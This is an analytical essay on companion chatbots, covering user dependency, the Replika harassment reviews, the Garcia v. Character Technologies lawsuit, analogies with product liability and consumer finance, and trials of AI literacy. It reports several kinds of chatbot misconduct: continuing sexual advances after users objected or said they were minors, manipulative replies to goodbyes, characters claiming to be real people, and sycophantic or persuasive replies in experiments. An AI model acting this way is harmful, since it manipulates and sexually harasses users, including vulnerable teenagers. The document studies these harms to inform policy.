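The most detailed evidence on how these controls fail comes from reviews of Replika. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews from 2017 to 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. They used a language model to find complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot and checked its selections by hand, which left 800 reviews.

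In 22% of these, the chatbot kept making advances after the user had objected. In 11%, a safety measure had failed. Some users had repeatedly downvoted the messages or told the chatbot to stop. Others had chosen a non-romantic relationship, and a few had paid for a setting such as "sibling" or "mentor". About 12% complained that the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual exchange and then asked them to pay to continue. If the company designed these offers deliberately, as many reviewers believed, downvoting was unlikely to stop them.

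The reviews show that some users did what the app expected of them and still received unwanted advances. They aren't enough to estimate how often the controls fail. Harassment complaints never made up more than 3% of a month's reviews, and people whose chatbot stopped when asked had no reason to mention it.

Complaints peaked in December 2022, when Replika's male avatars gained the ability to send erotic selfies, and fell considerably after the company restricted sexual features. Press coverage and other factors also changed, but the restriction probably did far more to reduce complaints than users' downvotes. It also left other users grieving for their companions. A blanket restriction meant to stop unsolicited content can therefore hurt emotionally dependent users.

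Leaving a chatbot works better against unsolicited content than against dependency, at least at first. In 10% of the harassment reviews, the chatbot turned sexual early on, sometimes within minutes. A user who has known a companion for five minutes can delete it and lose little, but only after receiving the unwanted message. Leaving is harder for people like those Chen and Hiniker interviewed, some of whom received unwanted sexual advances from a companion they loved.

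Users had little recourse in both studies of content. Replika users pleaded with the developers in public reviews, and Character.AI did not remove the character even after academic researchers reported it. Replika restricted its sexual features only after a regulator intervened and journalists covered the problem.

### What users can do for themselves

Switching apps can make a large difference because companion apps vary so much. In De Freitas and colleagues' figures, PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to more than half of all goodbyes, and Flourish gave none. But few users will have seen those figures, which date from 2025 and may no longer be accurate. Users who switch also have to start again with a companion that doesn't know them.

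Running a model on one's own computer protects against a company's updates, price rises and bankruptcy. A technically skilled user could also adjust the model's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did. Most people would find this too difficult. Running a model locally also does nothing to stop the user becoming attached, and nobody else is there to notice or fix a model that produces disturbing material. I expect it to help people who fear losing a companion much more than it helps people who want to depend on one less.

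Personal limits on chatbot use are worth trying, since heavier use is associated with worse outcomes, but nobody has shown that such limits reduce dependency. UBC News reports that some users cut back by taking up other activities, such as drawing, writing or gaming. For people with an emotional attachment to a chatbot, building relationships with other people helped most. This is sensible but hard for someone who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody to talk to.

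Other users can offer advice, such as how to save conversations or rewrite a character's description. On some services, a user can edit an unwanted reply so that the story continues differently. This may prevent another unwanted message, but only after the user has read the first one.

### Adults and minors

Adults who are not yet attached to a companion chatbot have reasonable means of avoiding dependency. They can pick a less manipulative app, choose a colder tone or leave without much regret. The main obstacle is that they may not see any reason to do so. Once they are dependent, they have a reason but are much less able to act on it, and the platform can make leaving harder. Making adults responsible for avoiding dependency is therefore most defensible at the start of a relationship and becomes less so as dependency develops.

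Adults can reduce the number of unsolicited messages and can usually leave a new app without losing much. But they can't reliably prevent the first message, and they have little recourse after it arrives. Adults who want sexual role-play on some evenings but not others have especially little control, because the settings that Replika's reviewers described could not even keep a companion platonic.

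The evidence on minors is thinner. The large experiments in Britain, France and the United States enrolled adults, so much of what we know about minors comes from teenagers' own accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi narrowed 895,600 Reddit posts to 3,930 that a language model classed as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They could not verify anyone's age, and they searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the results do not show how common these problems are.

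The posts show that knowing about dependency is often not enough to overcome it. One user kept choosing the chatbot over revision with exams approaching. Another knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if this would hurt it. Teenagers also have fewer alternatives, since they may need an adult's permission or money to get professional help, so they are probably less able than adults to reduce their dependency. But cutting them off suddenly has drawbacks too. One user had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost it because of an age restriction. Another had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to speak to a crush.

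Minors are the least able to protect themselves from unsolicited sexual content. One user described a character that continued with sexual language and unwanted touching after the user said they were underage, which should be the most effective instruction a user can give. Some Replika reviewers reported the same thing. A teenager can close the app but may be too embarrassed to tell a parent why, and a parent who doesn't know about the messages can't change the settings or complain to the company.

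## The comparison with consumer product safety

Product safety law has long dealt with people who can't fully protect themselves from the things they buy. It divides the work of preventing harm between the maker and the user.

A heater has a design defect if it sets fire to the carpet when it tips over and a cheap switch would have cut the power. The maker is responsible because children and dogs predictably knock heaters over. Even a well-designed heater has to get hot, so the maker must also warn people not to cover it, and the owner must follow the warning. An owner who removes the grille to toast bread has misused the heater and will usually bear the loss.

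Manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a warning doesn't excuse every defect. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers shouldn't rely on them, which nobody would accept as a substitute for working brakes.

The law can enforce this division through safety standards that apply before anyone is hurt, or through lawsuits afterwards. Some lawsuits require proof that the maker was careless, while strict liability makes the maker pay for harm from a defective product without that proof. One common test of a defect is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raine family frames its claim against OpenAI this way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

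### How American policy moved from drivers to cars

For much of the twentieth century, American road safety policy concentrated on drivers. Safety councils, schools and the police taught people to drive carefully and punished those who didn't, and the car industry helped pay for the campaigns. A popular phrase for the cause of accidents was "the nut behind the wheel". This was responsibilization in the strict sense, because carmakers could have reduced some of the same risk themselves.

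The arrangement lasted for decades, even though more than 30,000 people died on American roads in most years from the mid-1930s. Each death looked like the result of somebody's bad driving, so more deaths seemed to call for better drivers. Harm that outsiders can see is therefore not always enough to end responsibilization.

Injury research offered a different explanation. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, studied crash injuries at Cornell University. Safety researchers came to distinguish the crash itself from a "second collision", in which the driver hits the steering column or is thrown from the car. Even when bad driving caused the crash, the car's design greatly affected whether people survived the second collision.

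In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year with almost no open opposition.

The act required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards, which took effect in 1968, included seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash. Manufacturers that discovered safety defects after sale also had to tell owners. In 1966, a federal appeals court held that carmakers had no duty to design cars for collisions because colliding is not a car's intended purpose, but two years later another appeals court rejected that reasoning because collisions are foreseeable. OpenAI's defence in the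 Raine case, which cites "unintended use", may face a similar objection.

Traffic deaths created the pressure for the 1966 act, crash research focused it on cars rather than drivers, and the Nader scandal gave politicians an occasion to act. Of these, only the deaths resulted directly from leaving safety to drivers, so the arrangement partly undermined itself. Experiments on chatbots' warm personalities and manipulative replies to users' goodbyes could show that design contributes to harm that otherwise looks like the result of a user's weakness, as crash research did for cars.

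Drivers still had to fasten their seat belts after 1966, and regulators later pushed carmakers to install a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. A safeguard that made companion chatbots colder could meet the same resistance.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The mother of the 14-year-old Florida boy who died in 2024 sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would put it outside product liability law, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

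In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida) let all but one type of the mother's claims proceed. The ruling explains that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so it separates the app from what the characters said. It treats Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the characters' human mannerisms, the lack of a way to report problems, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

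The last two are failures to provide user-side measures. A company could fix them by adding a report button and a content setting, which would give users more to do. Product liability can therefore add to users' responsibilities as well as reduce them.

The judge also found that the mother had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. This reasoning resembles the test of competence in Garland's account.

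The law on warnings is less favourable to users. Under the Florida cases the judge cited, someone who didn't read a warning, or already knew the risk, can't win a claim for failure to warn. The mother's claim survived because she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. A prominent notice could weaken a similar claim by another parent even if it didn't protect the child. A claim about the app's design might still survive.

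The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge was "not prepared" at that point to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the free-speech defence open. In July 2025, the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review.

In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the two companies agreed to settle and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. Dawn reports that the agreement also covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties did not disclose its terms. *Garcia* therefore shows that a product claim against a companion app can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that such an app is defective.

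Later decisions have only partly clarified the law. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court would not extend product liability to social media. Plaintiffs can evidently win a design case without calling the platform a product, but they must then prove negligence. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over two deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned the overlap with state cases, so it didn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

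Companies still dispute the point. In another case, Google argued in May that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled part of this dispute through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the directive covers only products placed on the market after that date.

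The directive addresses some of the ways software differs from a heater. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects that arise after release. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

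Claimants can also recover for damage to psychological health, but only if the damage is medically recognized, so a dependent user without a diagnosis would probably get nothing. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from what counts as a product. Companies will probably argue that a chatbot's replies are information too, so European courts may have to make much the same distinction as the judge in *Garcia*.

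### Where the comparison fails

Some legal scholars think product law can handle companion chatbots. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) describes Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's proposal to treat harmful companion algorithms as design defects. This works best when someone can identify a removable feature, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, though companions are otherwise very different from a product like a heater.

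The first difference is that the platform can keep changing a companion app after release. A heater's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, but an app that passes a safety test in March may behave differently after an update in April. Product law has some precedent for duties that continue after sale, since carmakers had to report defects discovered later, and the EU directive goes further.

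Chatbots also adapt to the people who use them. We can learn something about most drivers from a crash test with a few dummies, but a small set of test conversations can't show what a companion will say to a particular user after a year. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027, in press), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that users can become vulnerable through the interaction itself, in ways nobody could fully specify in advance. A rule that protects only groups known to be vulnerable, such as children, would miss an adult who became vulnerable after signing up.

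Unlike a heater, a chatbot can also contradict its own warning. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but the *Garcia* complaint alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. A user may read the notice once and then receive many messages that suggest the opposite.

Dependency develops over months and has many possible causes, and this is the difference from consumer products that is hardest for the law to handle. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that many factors influence suicides, which makes it difficult to show what role a chatbot played. The complaint in *Garcia* said that the boy's therapist, unaware that he was using Character.AI, had blamed social media for his problems.

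Even good experimental evidence may not help an individual user in court. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a warm chatbot produced roughly one extra person with signs of dependency for every 23 users. If a platform gave a warm chatbot to a million people and 250,000 showed these signs, then at the trial's rate about 43,000 of them, or one in six, would not have shown them with a cold chatbot. Without other evidence, none of the 250,000 could show that the warm design was more likely than not to have caused their dependency, which is the usual standard in American civil cases. A court could therefore reject every claim even though the design had harmed tens of thousands of people. A regulator could set a standard for all users without having to identify which of them had been harmed.

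Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks that EU law, which rests on individual rights and product rules, has the wrong foundations for harms from companion AI used for emotional support and mental health. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu argues that reasoning about rights doesn't fit harm that arises within a relationship, that fixed categories of vulnerable people don't fit vulnerability that develops through use, and that product rules don't fit a system that needs continuous oversight.

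Wu proposes a "relational duty of care", triggered by a user's serious need and borne mainly by the company that operates the application. The duty would guide how courts and regulators interpret fundamental rights and the more flexible product safety standards, without replacing existing law or making the company a doctor. The directive's rules on updates partly answer the third criticism, but a right to compensation after an injury is different from a duty to notice that someone is getting worse.

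In the United States, the law professor Clare Huntington makes a related proposal. According to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she thinks product liability law should take account of the continuing emotional relationship between user and chatbot, and that lawmakers should adapt ideas about vulnerability and care from family law.

### Does continuing control strengthen the case for makers' duties?

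In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that a maker is no less responsible for a product that changes with each user than for one that doesn't. They treat chatbots as a kind of fiction and compare them with novels and video games in four respects: how much control the creator has, whether the fictional world changes, how actively people take part, and whether the experience has natural stopping points.

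A novelist controls every word but can't change copies already sold. Goethe, for example, could not revise readers' copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* after reports that it had inspired suicides. Game developers control less of what happens in each game, but they can monitor players and issue updates. Chatbot companies control individual sentences even less, since users help create the story, but they can monitor conversations closely, notice recurring harm and change the system for everyone.

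Voinea and colleagues hold a company morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. On this view, a company is responsible if it can foresee a type of harm, such as unhealthy attachment, and could reduce the risk, even if it can't predict a particular reply. Its responsibility is greater if it deliberately makes the fiction hard to keep separate from real life, for example by having a companion say it missed the user. If serious harm persists despite the company's efforts, withdrawing the product may be the right course.

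This argument is about moral responsibility, so it doesn't establish who should be legally liable. Some of the measures that Voinea and colleagues recommend, such as disclaimers and usage tracking, leave much of the work to users. But their central point is a good answer to the objection about change after sale, because a platform can correct its model without asking users to do anything, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in for repair.

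A platform's continuing control over its chatbot is less helpful with the other differences from consumer products. Teo and colleagues point out that human-like qualities often arise from the language itself, without being designed, and that developers may not be able to control them fully. This is a good reason not to demand that a chatbot never produce a harmful reply, but a platform can still measure how often such replies occur and make them rarer. Detecting dependency early is harder and might require the platform to examine very private conversations. A court also can't infer the cause of one person's distress from the platform's control, but the platform can compare versions of its chatbot across many users, so it is in the best position to learn which designs increase the risk.

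Correcting a chatbot can also harm users, as Replika's restrictions on erotic role-play did, so a duty to correct would have to cover how the company makes the change.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability for AI could discourage systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial" because courts see the injuries more easily than the benefits. This is a serious objection to making companies pay for every harm linked to a companion chatbot, but it has less force against a duty to remove a feature that keeps people talking after they have tried to leave.

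The differences from ordinary products therefore strengthen the case for continuing duties to test, monitor and correct more than they strengthen the case for strict liability after an injury. These differences don't show that companies will use their control voluntarily. Voinea and colleagues cite Replika's update as evidence that a company can intervene quickly when it notices a problem, but that update came only after the Italian regulator stepped in.

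## The comparison with financial literacy and consumer finance

In some ways, consumer finance is a closer match for companion chatbots than heaters or cars are. For decades, the usual response to people's trouble with debt and pensions was to teach them about money, and Giesler and Veresiu include the financially literate consumer in their four kinds of responsible consumer. After the 2008 financial crisis, several governments moved part of the responsibility back to lenders. Finance therefore shows both how well the teaching worked and what can happen when a state stops relying on it.

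### Teaching people to manage money

The financial-literacy approach starts from disclosure. The law requires lenders and fund managers to publish their interest rates, fees and risks, then leaves customers to choose. Many customers can't make much use of this information, so schools, employers, charities and banks offer courses on budgeting, compound interest, comparing loans and saving for retirement. If the approach works, a course improves people's knowledge, the knowledge improves their decisions, and the decisions leave them better off.

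The approach has advantages. A mortgage that would ruin one family may suit another, so a ban could hurt people who know what they are doing. Well-taught borrowers can also apply what they have learned to products that no regulator has examined yet.

The law professor Lauren Willis is the best-known critic of financial literacy education. *Against Financial Literacy Education* (Willis 2008) argues that financial products change too quickly for lessons to keep up, that most people start with too few of the skills they need, and that financial firms can reach consumers far more effectively than teachers can. She also thinks the lessons do harm, because some people become more confident without becoming more able and then make worse decisions. In her view, the approach shames them when they get into trouble and weakens calls for regulation. If she is right, financial education sets off two of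 the feedback loops that could sustain the shift of responsibility onto chatbot users: self-blame and the crowding out of collective remedies.

In *The Financial Education Fallacy*, Willis (2011) supposes for the sake of argument that education could work, and asks what it would require. It would have to begin with arithmetic, since more than 40% of American baby boomers nearing retirement could not divide lottery winnings among five people. The old rule of spending no more than 28% of monthly income on a mortgage was easy to apply when payments stayed level, but borrowers now face payments that change. Teachers would have to return whenever products changed, and adapt their lessons to each person's circumstances. They would also have to address bias and emotion, which lead even knowledgeable people to decide badly. A lesson in caution would help an overconfident borrower but could paralyse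 an anxious one, so someone would first have to assess each person's psychology.

Willis thinks effective financial education would undermine autonomy, although people often defend education as the option that best respects it. Few people want the lessons. When credit card companies warned thousands of customers that they were at risk of falling behind and offered them a free online course, 0.4% tried to log in and 0.03% finished. Effective education would therefore have to be compulsory, and it would have to change how people feel about money and risk. Teachers would also have to tell students what to do, such as how much of their income to put into a mortgage. Students who obeyed would not really be choosing for themselves, but would still bear the blame if things went wrong.

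Willis favours free professional advice, automatic enrolment in pensions, bans on some products, and rules that stop sellers from profiting when customers do badly. She notes that financial firms pay for financial education even when they don't control what it teaches, and thinks they do so because they fear the regulation they might otherwise face.

*Financial Literacy Education Under Attack*, a 2008 post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, argues that society can have both financial education and regulation, though it accepts that regulation would be the better choice if only one were possible. It adds that people keep what they have learned even if a government repeals a consumer law. It also treats the industry's motives for supporting education as irrelevant so long as the industry doesn't control the content. This is a fair answer to anyone who opposes education simply because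 banks like it. It doesn't address the worry that education will crowd out regulation, because having both depends on voters and legislators still wanting regulation once the courses exist.

### What the trials of financial education found

Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, reached different conclusions about whether education changes what people do.

*Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 earlier studies and found that attempts to improve financial literacy explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour, and even less among people on low incomes. The effects also faded, and even courses with many hours of teaching had a negligible effect 20 months later. People who scored well on tests of financial knowledge tended to manage money better, but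 much of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for traits such as a habit of planning ahead.

Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, combined 76 randomized experiments covering more than 160,000 participants. Education raised financial knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improved behaviour by about 0.1, with smaller effects on borrowing than on saving and budgeting. These effects remained after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

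The two results are closer than they look, because they use different units. When half the participants receive the lessons, an effect of *d* standard deviations explains roughly *d*²/4 of the variation in the outcome. The 0.1 standard deviations in the later analysis correspond to 0.25% of the variation, and the 0.1% in the earlier one to about 0.06 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.1, the average person who took a course would manage money better than about 54% of people who didn't, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

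The remaining disagreement probably comes mostly from the studies each team had. In 2014 there were few randomized trials, so Fernandes and colleagues included many studies without random assignment. Including those studies can't by itself explain their lower figure, because people who sign up for a course are often already motivated, which tends to make courses look more effective than they are. The newer trials may have tested better courses. Kaiser and colleagues also allowed for real differences in how well courses work, which gives a few very large and disappointing studies less influence over the average. They saw no clear sign that effects fade quickly, but few of their trials followed people for long, so what remains after two years is still unknown.

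Willis was therefore too pessimistic about whether education can change behaviour at all. But a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is a modest help to people who already have reasonable choices, and the trials don't show that education can replace rules about what lenders may sell.

### Mortgage rules after 2008

*Consumer de-responsibilization* (Pellandini-Simányi and Conte, 2021) examines how policymakers in the United Kingdom, Hungary and Switzerland justified new mortgage rules after the 2008–9 crisis. It defines de-responsibilization as a shift of responsibility from consumers to the state and financial institutions.

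The three countries had different problems. In Britain, some lenders had taken borrowers' word for their income. Rules that took effect in 2014 made lenders responsible for verifying income and checking that borrowers could still pay if interest rates rose. In Hungary, many households had borrowed in Swiss francs because the interest was lower, and their payments rose sharply when the forint fell. The government restricted new foreign-currency mortgages, let borrowers repay existing ones at a favourable exchange rate, with the banks bearing the loss, and later converted most of the rest into forints. Switzerland had no comparable wave of defaults, but its regulator worried about rising house prices and household debt. From 2012, buyers had to put down at least 10% of the property's value from money outside their occupational pension and pay down the loan on a schedule.

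Pellandini-Simányi and Conte find two changes in thinking behind these measures. Before the crisis, policymakers thought of borrowers as small entrepreneurs who weigh risks and returns. Afterwards, they thought of them as people with limited rationality who make predictable mistakes even when the paperwork is clear. Policymakers' moral view of the market also shifted from a deontological one, concerned with whether people respect rights and duties, to a consequentialist one, concerned with results. On the earlier view, a clearly worded mortgage that a couple has little chance of repaying is fair because the lender was honest and the couple agreed freely. On the later view, it is a bad loan because of its likely consequences for the couple.

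The state imposed the new limits directly, which is closer to traditional command than to the indirect rule Foucault called governmentality. But borrowers still had to compare loans, choose one and bear the consequences. Pellandini-Simányi and Conte call this combination "controlled freedom" and regard it as a new form of neoliberalism, because the rules protect the mortgage market by excluding the borrowers most likely to damage it.

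### What the reversal suggests about self-sustainment

Mortgage lending counts against the idea that leaving a risk to consumers always sustains itself. Lenders sold loans that borrowers couldn't manage, and the growing losses led governments to step in.

In the financial crisis, bad mortgages threatened banks, and bank failures threatened everyone else, including people who had never borrowed. Governments therefore had strong reasons to intervene whether or not borrowers complained or blamed themselves. Dependency on a companion chatbot harms users and their families but poses no comparable threat to everyone else, so the crisis is a poor guide to what would happen with a harm that stays private.

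Willis observed in 2011 that financial education had gained renewed political support after the recession, even though better-informed households could hardly have prevented the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The financial crisis therefore strengthened support for both education and regulation. The deaths linked to chatbots could have a similar effect, leading to both AI lessons in schools and new duties on platforms.

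A government can also try to shift responsibility back to borrowers. *Responsible lending axed* (Ormsby, 2020) reported that Australia planned to remove its responsible lending obligations and replace "lender beware" with a principle of borrower responsibility, to encourage lending during the pandemic. The bill never passed the Senate, but the attempt came only about a decade after the financial crisis, and its supporters presented lenders' duties as an obstacle to recovery.

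### Who lost access to credit

A lender held responsible for bad loans can make fewer of them, most easily by refusing people with low or irregular incomes. Pellandini-Simányi and Conte argue that de-responsibilization works partly by excluding borrowers who may not be profitable enough.

Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues found evidence of this in data on all British mortgages. In 2014, regulators capped loans that were very large relative to the borrower's income at 15% of each lender's new mortgages. The cap did not forbid any household to borrow, but lenders close to it cut back on such loans, and other lenders only partly made up the difference. In areas that depended on the constrained lenders, low-income borrowers received less credit overall.

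Some people who went without a mortgage were probably better off, because they would have struggled to repay it. Others lost the chance to buy a home they could have afforded. *Mortgage Market Review*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy*, argues that Britain's more sensible sales rules were of limited use unless the government also dealt with what happens to people who default, and with housing policy as a whole. Hungary's early repayment scheme was also limited, because borrowers had to clear the whole debt at once. It therefore helped people with savings or access to another loan more than those in the worst trouble.

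A companion platform with a duty to prevent dependency might make the same calculation as a lender. The cheapest way to comply could be to turn away people who mention loneliness, depression or a recent bereavement. Some of them would be safer, but others would lose something that helped them cope at night and have no replacement. The duty therefore needs to cover how platforms treat people they consider risky, including whether those people get notice and another source of help.

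### The Consumer Duty

Britain has since gone beyond rules for particular loans. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, introduced the Consumer Duty in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. The Duty covers product design, price and value, how well customers understand products, and the support they receive.

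For example, an insurer might correctly explain how to cancel a policy, yet half the customers who start cancelling give up on the fourth screen. The insurer has complied with a pure disclosure rule, but under the Duty it should also notice the pattern, find out whether the process is putting people off, and fix it if so. The Duty doesn't make the firm liable for every bad result, and customers remain responsible for their own decisions. They can't sue over a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to a free ombudsman, which is more recourse than most chatbot users have.

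Firms must also check whether their efforts work. The law firm TLT's *FCA raises the bar on Consumer Duty outcomes monitoring* says the FCA expects them to find and address harm instead of relying on measures of process or activity. CMS's *FCA Review*, a summary by another law firm, reports that some firms could not show that changes to their products had improved results for customers. Some also relied too heavily on complaints, and the FCA warned that an absence of complaints doesn't necessarily mean customers are doing well. That warning also applies to companion chatbots, because users who depend on them may have several reasons not to complain.

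Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) describes a further review the FCA published on 27 July 2026. By then firms had been under the Duty for three years, yet CMS reports that some still collected data without being able to show how it led to decisions or better outcomes. In April 2026, A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* reported that the FCA saw improvement in firms' annual board reports but wanted more.

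These reviews mostly measure whether firms can document good outcomes, not whether customers are better off. Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration* made this point about an early review of retail banks, in which many of the FCA's criticisms concerned evidence more than conduct. Linklaters advises financial firms, so it has some reason to see the problem as paperwork, but the distinction is sound.

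A focus on results changed what was on sale in at least one case. In February 2024, the FCA announced that insurers with about 80% of the market had agreed to pause sales of GAP insurance, which covers the gap between a written-off car's value and what its owner paid or still owes. Insurers were paying out only 6% of premiums in claims. They were already subject to older rules on fair value, however, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to the Duty. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the Duty's overall effect on customers' finances.

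### Why attachment is not like a loan

A regulator can compare two mortgages by their interest rates, fees and repayment dates, and can judge whether one is affordable by comparing the payments with the borrower's income. A companion chatbot has a subscription price, but the main concern is how the relationship affects the rest of the user's life, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that effect.

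Measuring attachment itself doesn't solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that growing attachment to a chatbot need not be a bad sign, even when people enjoy using it less. Novelty also wears off in a good marriage while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues were more concerned that the chatbots created a desire for company without making people feel understood. A high attachment score could therefore come from a user in trouble or a contented one, whereas a borrower who owes twice what a house is worth clearly has a problem.

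A borrower also signs for a loan on a particular day, so the law can require a check beforehand, and a teacher can offer a lesson in the week when it is useful. Fernandes and colleagues recommended this "just-in-time" teaching because earlier lessons fade. Attachment to a chatbot has no such date. Research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. On the day someone downloads the app, there is no attachment to assess, and a few weeks later the person may not want to hear the lesson.

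Credit card debt is a better comparison than a mortgage in this respect, because it can build up through hundreds of small purchases, none of which feels like a decision to go into debt. But a cardholder gets a monthly statement showing the balance. A companion chatbot user gets nothing similar, and a count of hours spent chatting would be a crude substitute.

The largest difference is in what users already know. Financial education assumes that people would choose differently if they understood the product, which is often true of someone who can't work out compound interest. The interviews showed that many companion users already know the risks and stay. They may well not notice their own dependency forming, but they can't learn from a general lesson about chatbots whether it is. Emotion also gets in the way of a borrower's financial decision, whereas it is the reason someone in love with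 a companion uses the product.

### Does AI literacy help?

AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how these systems work and where they mislead, might still succeed where financial education has been weak. Recent trials support this possibility more than one would expect from Willis's argument.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their mind. Some first read a one-paragraph warning that such models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% on average, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. In absolute terms the reduction was about two points on a 100-point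 scale, which is still a good result for such a short warning. The effect was clearer in the first experiment than in the second.

A longer lesson also worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a game in which they took the role of a language model being trained, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards certain hotels. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the control group. Fewer of them gave to charity too, so the game didn't only make them reject bad requests.

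In both studies, participants learned to resist someone who wanted something from them. Orchinik and Rand base their warning on the theory that people become guarded when they recognize an attempt to persuade them. That theory may not apply to a companion chatbot whose user wants warmth and does not want to resist it.

A third experiment was closer to companionship, and its results were less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference to how they saw it. Banners that explained the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. People probably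 find it harder to resist someone who agrees with them than someone who argues against them, even when they know what that person is doing.

Research on older media shows a similar gap between spotting a tactic and judging well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognize it, but did not make them better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Results with students are also mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not stop students from relying on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

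None of these trials measured attachment. The nearest evidence is correlational and concerns dependence on AI generally. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, greater AI literacy did not significantly weaken the link between students' anxiety about AI and their dependence on it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* lists as future work a trial of AI-literacy training to reduce reliance on AI for reassurance. Researchers could run a similar trial on attachment by repeating Kirk and colleagues' experiment, teaching half the participants how companions create attachment, and comparing the two halves a few months after access to the chatbot ends.

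Evaluations of user education would need to measure what people do, since a quiz can't show whether a lesson has changed anyone's habits. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of research on AI-literacy training for teachers, which has relied largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

Reaching the people who most need education may be harder than teaching them. Willis found that people who volunteer for financial courses already know more and plan better than those who don't. The teenagers who most need help with companion chatbots may be similarly hard to reach. *I am here for you* (2025), in which adolescents reacted to imagined chatbot conversations, suggests that those with more distress and weaker relationships may be more motivated to seek a chatbot's support. The study recommends AI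 literacy for them and their parents. A school could make the lesson compulsory, but a lonely 15-year-old may understand it and still use the app.

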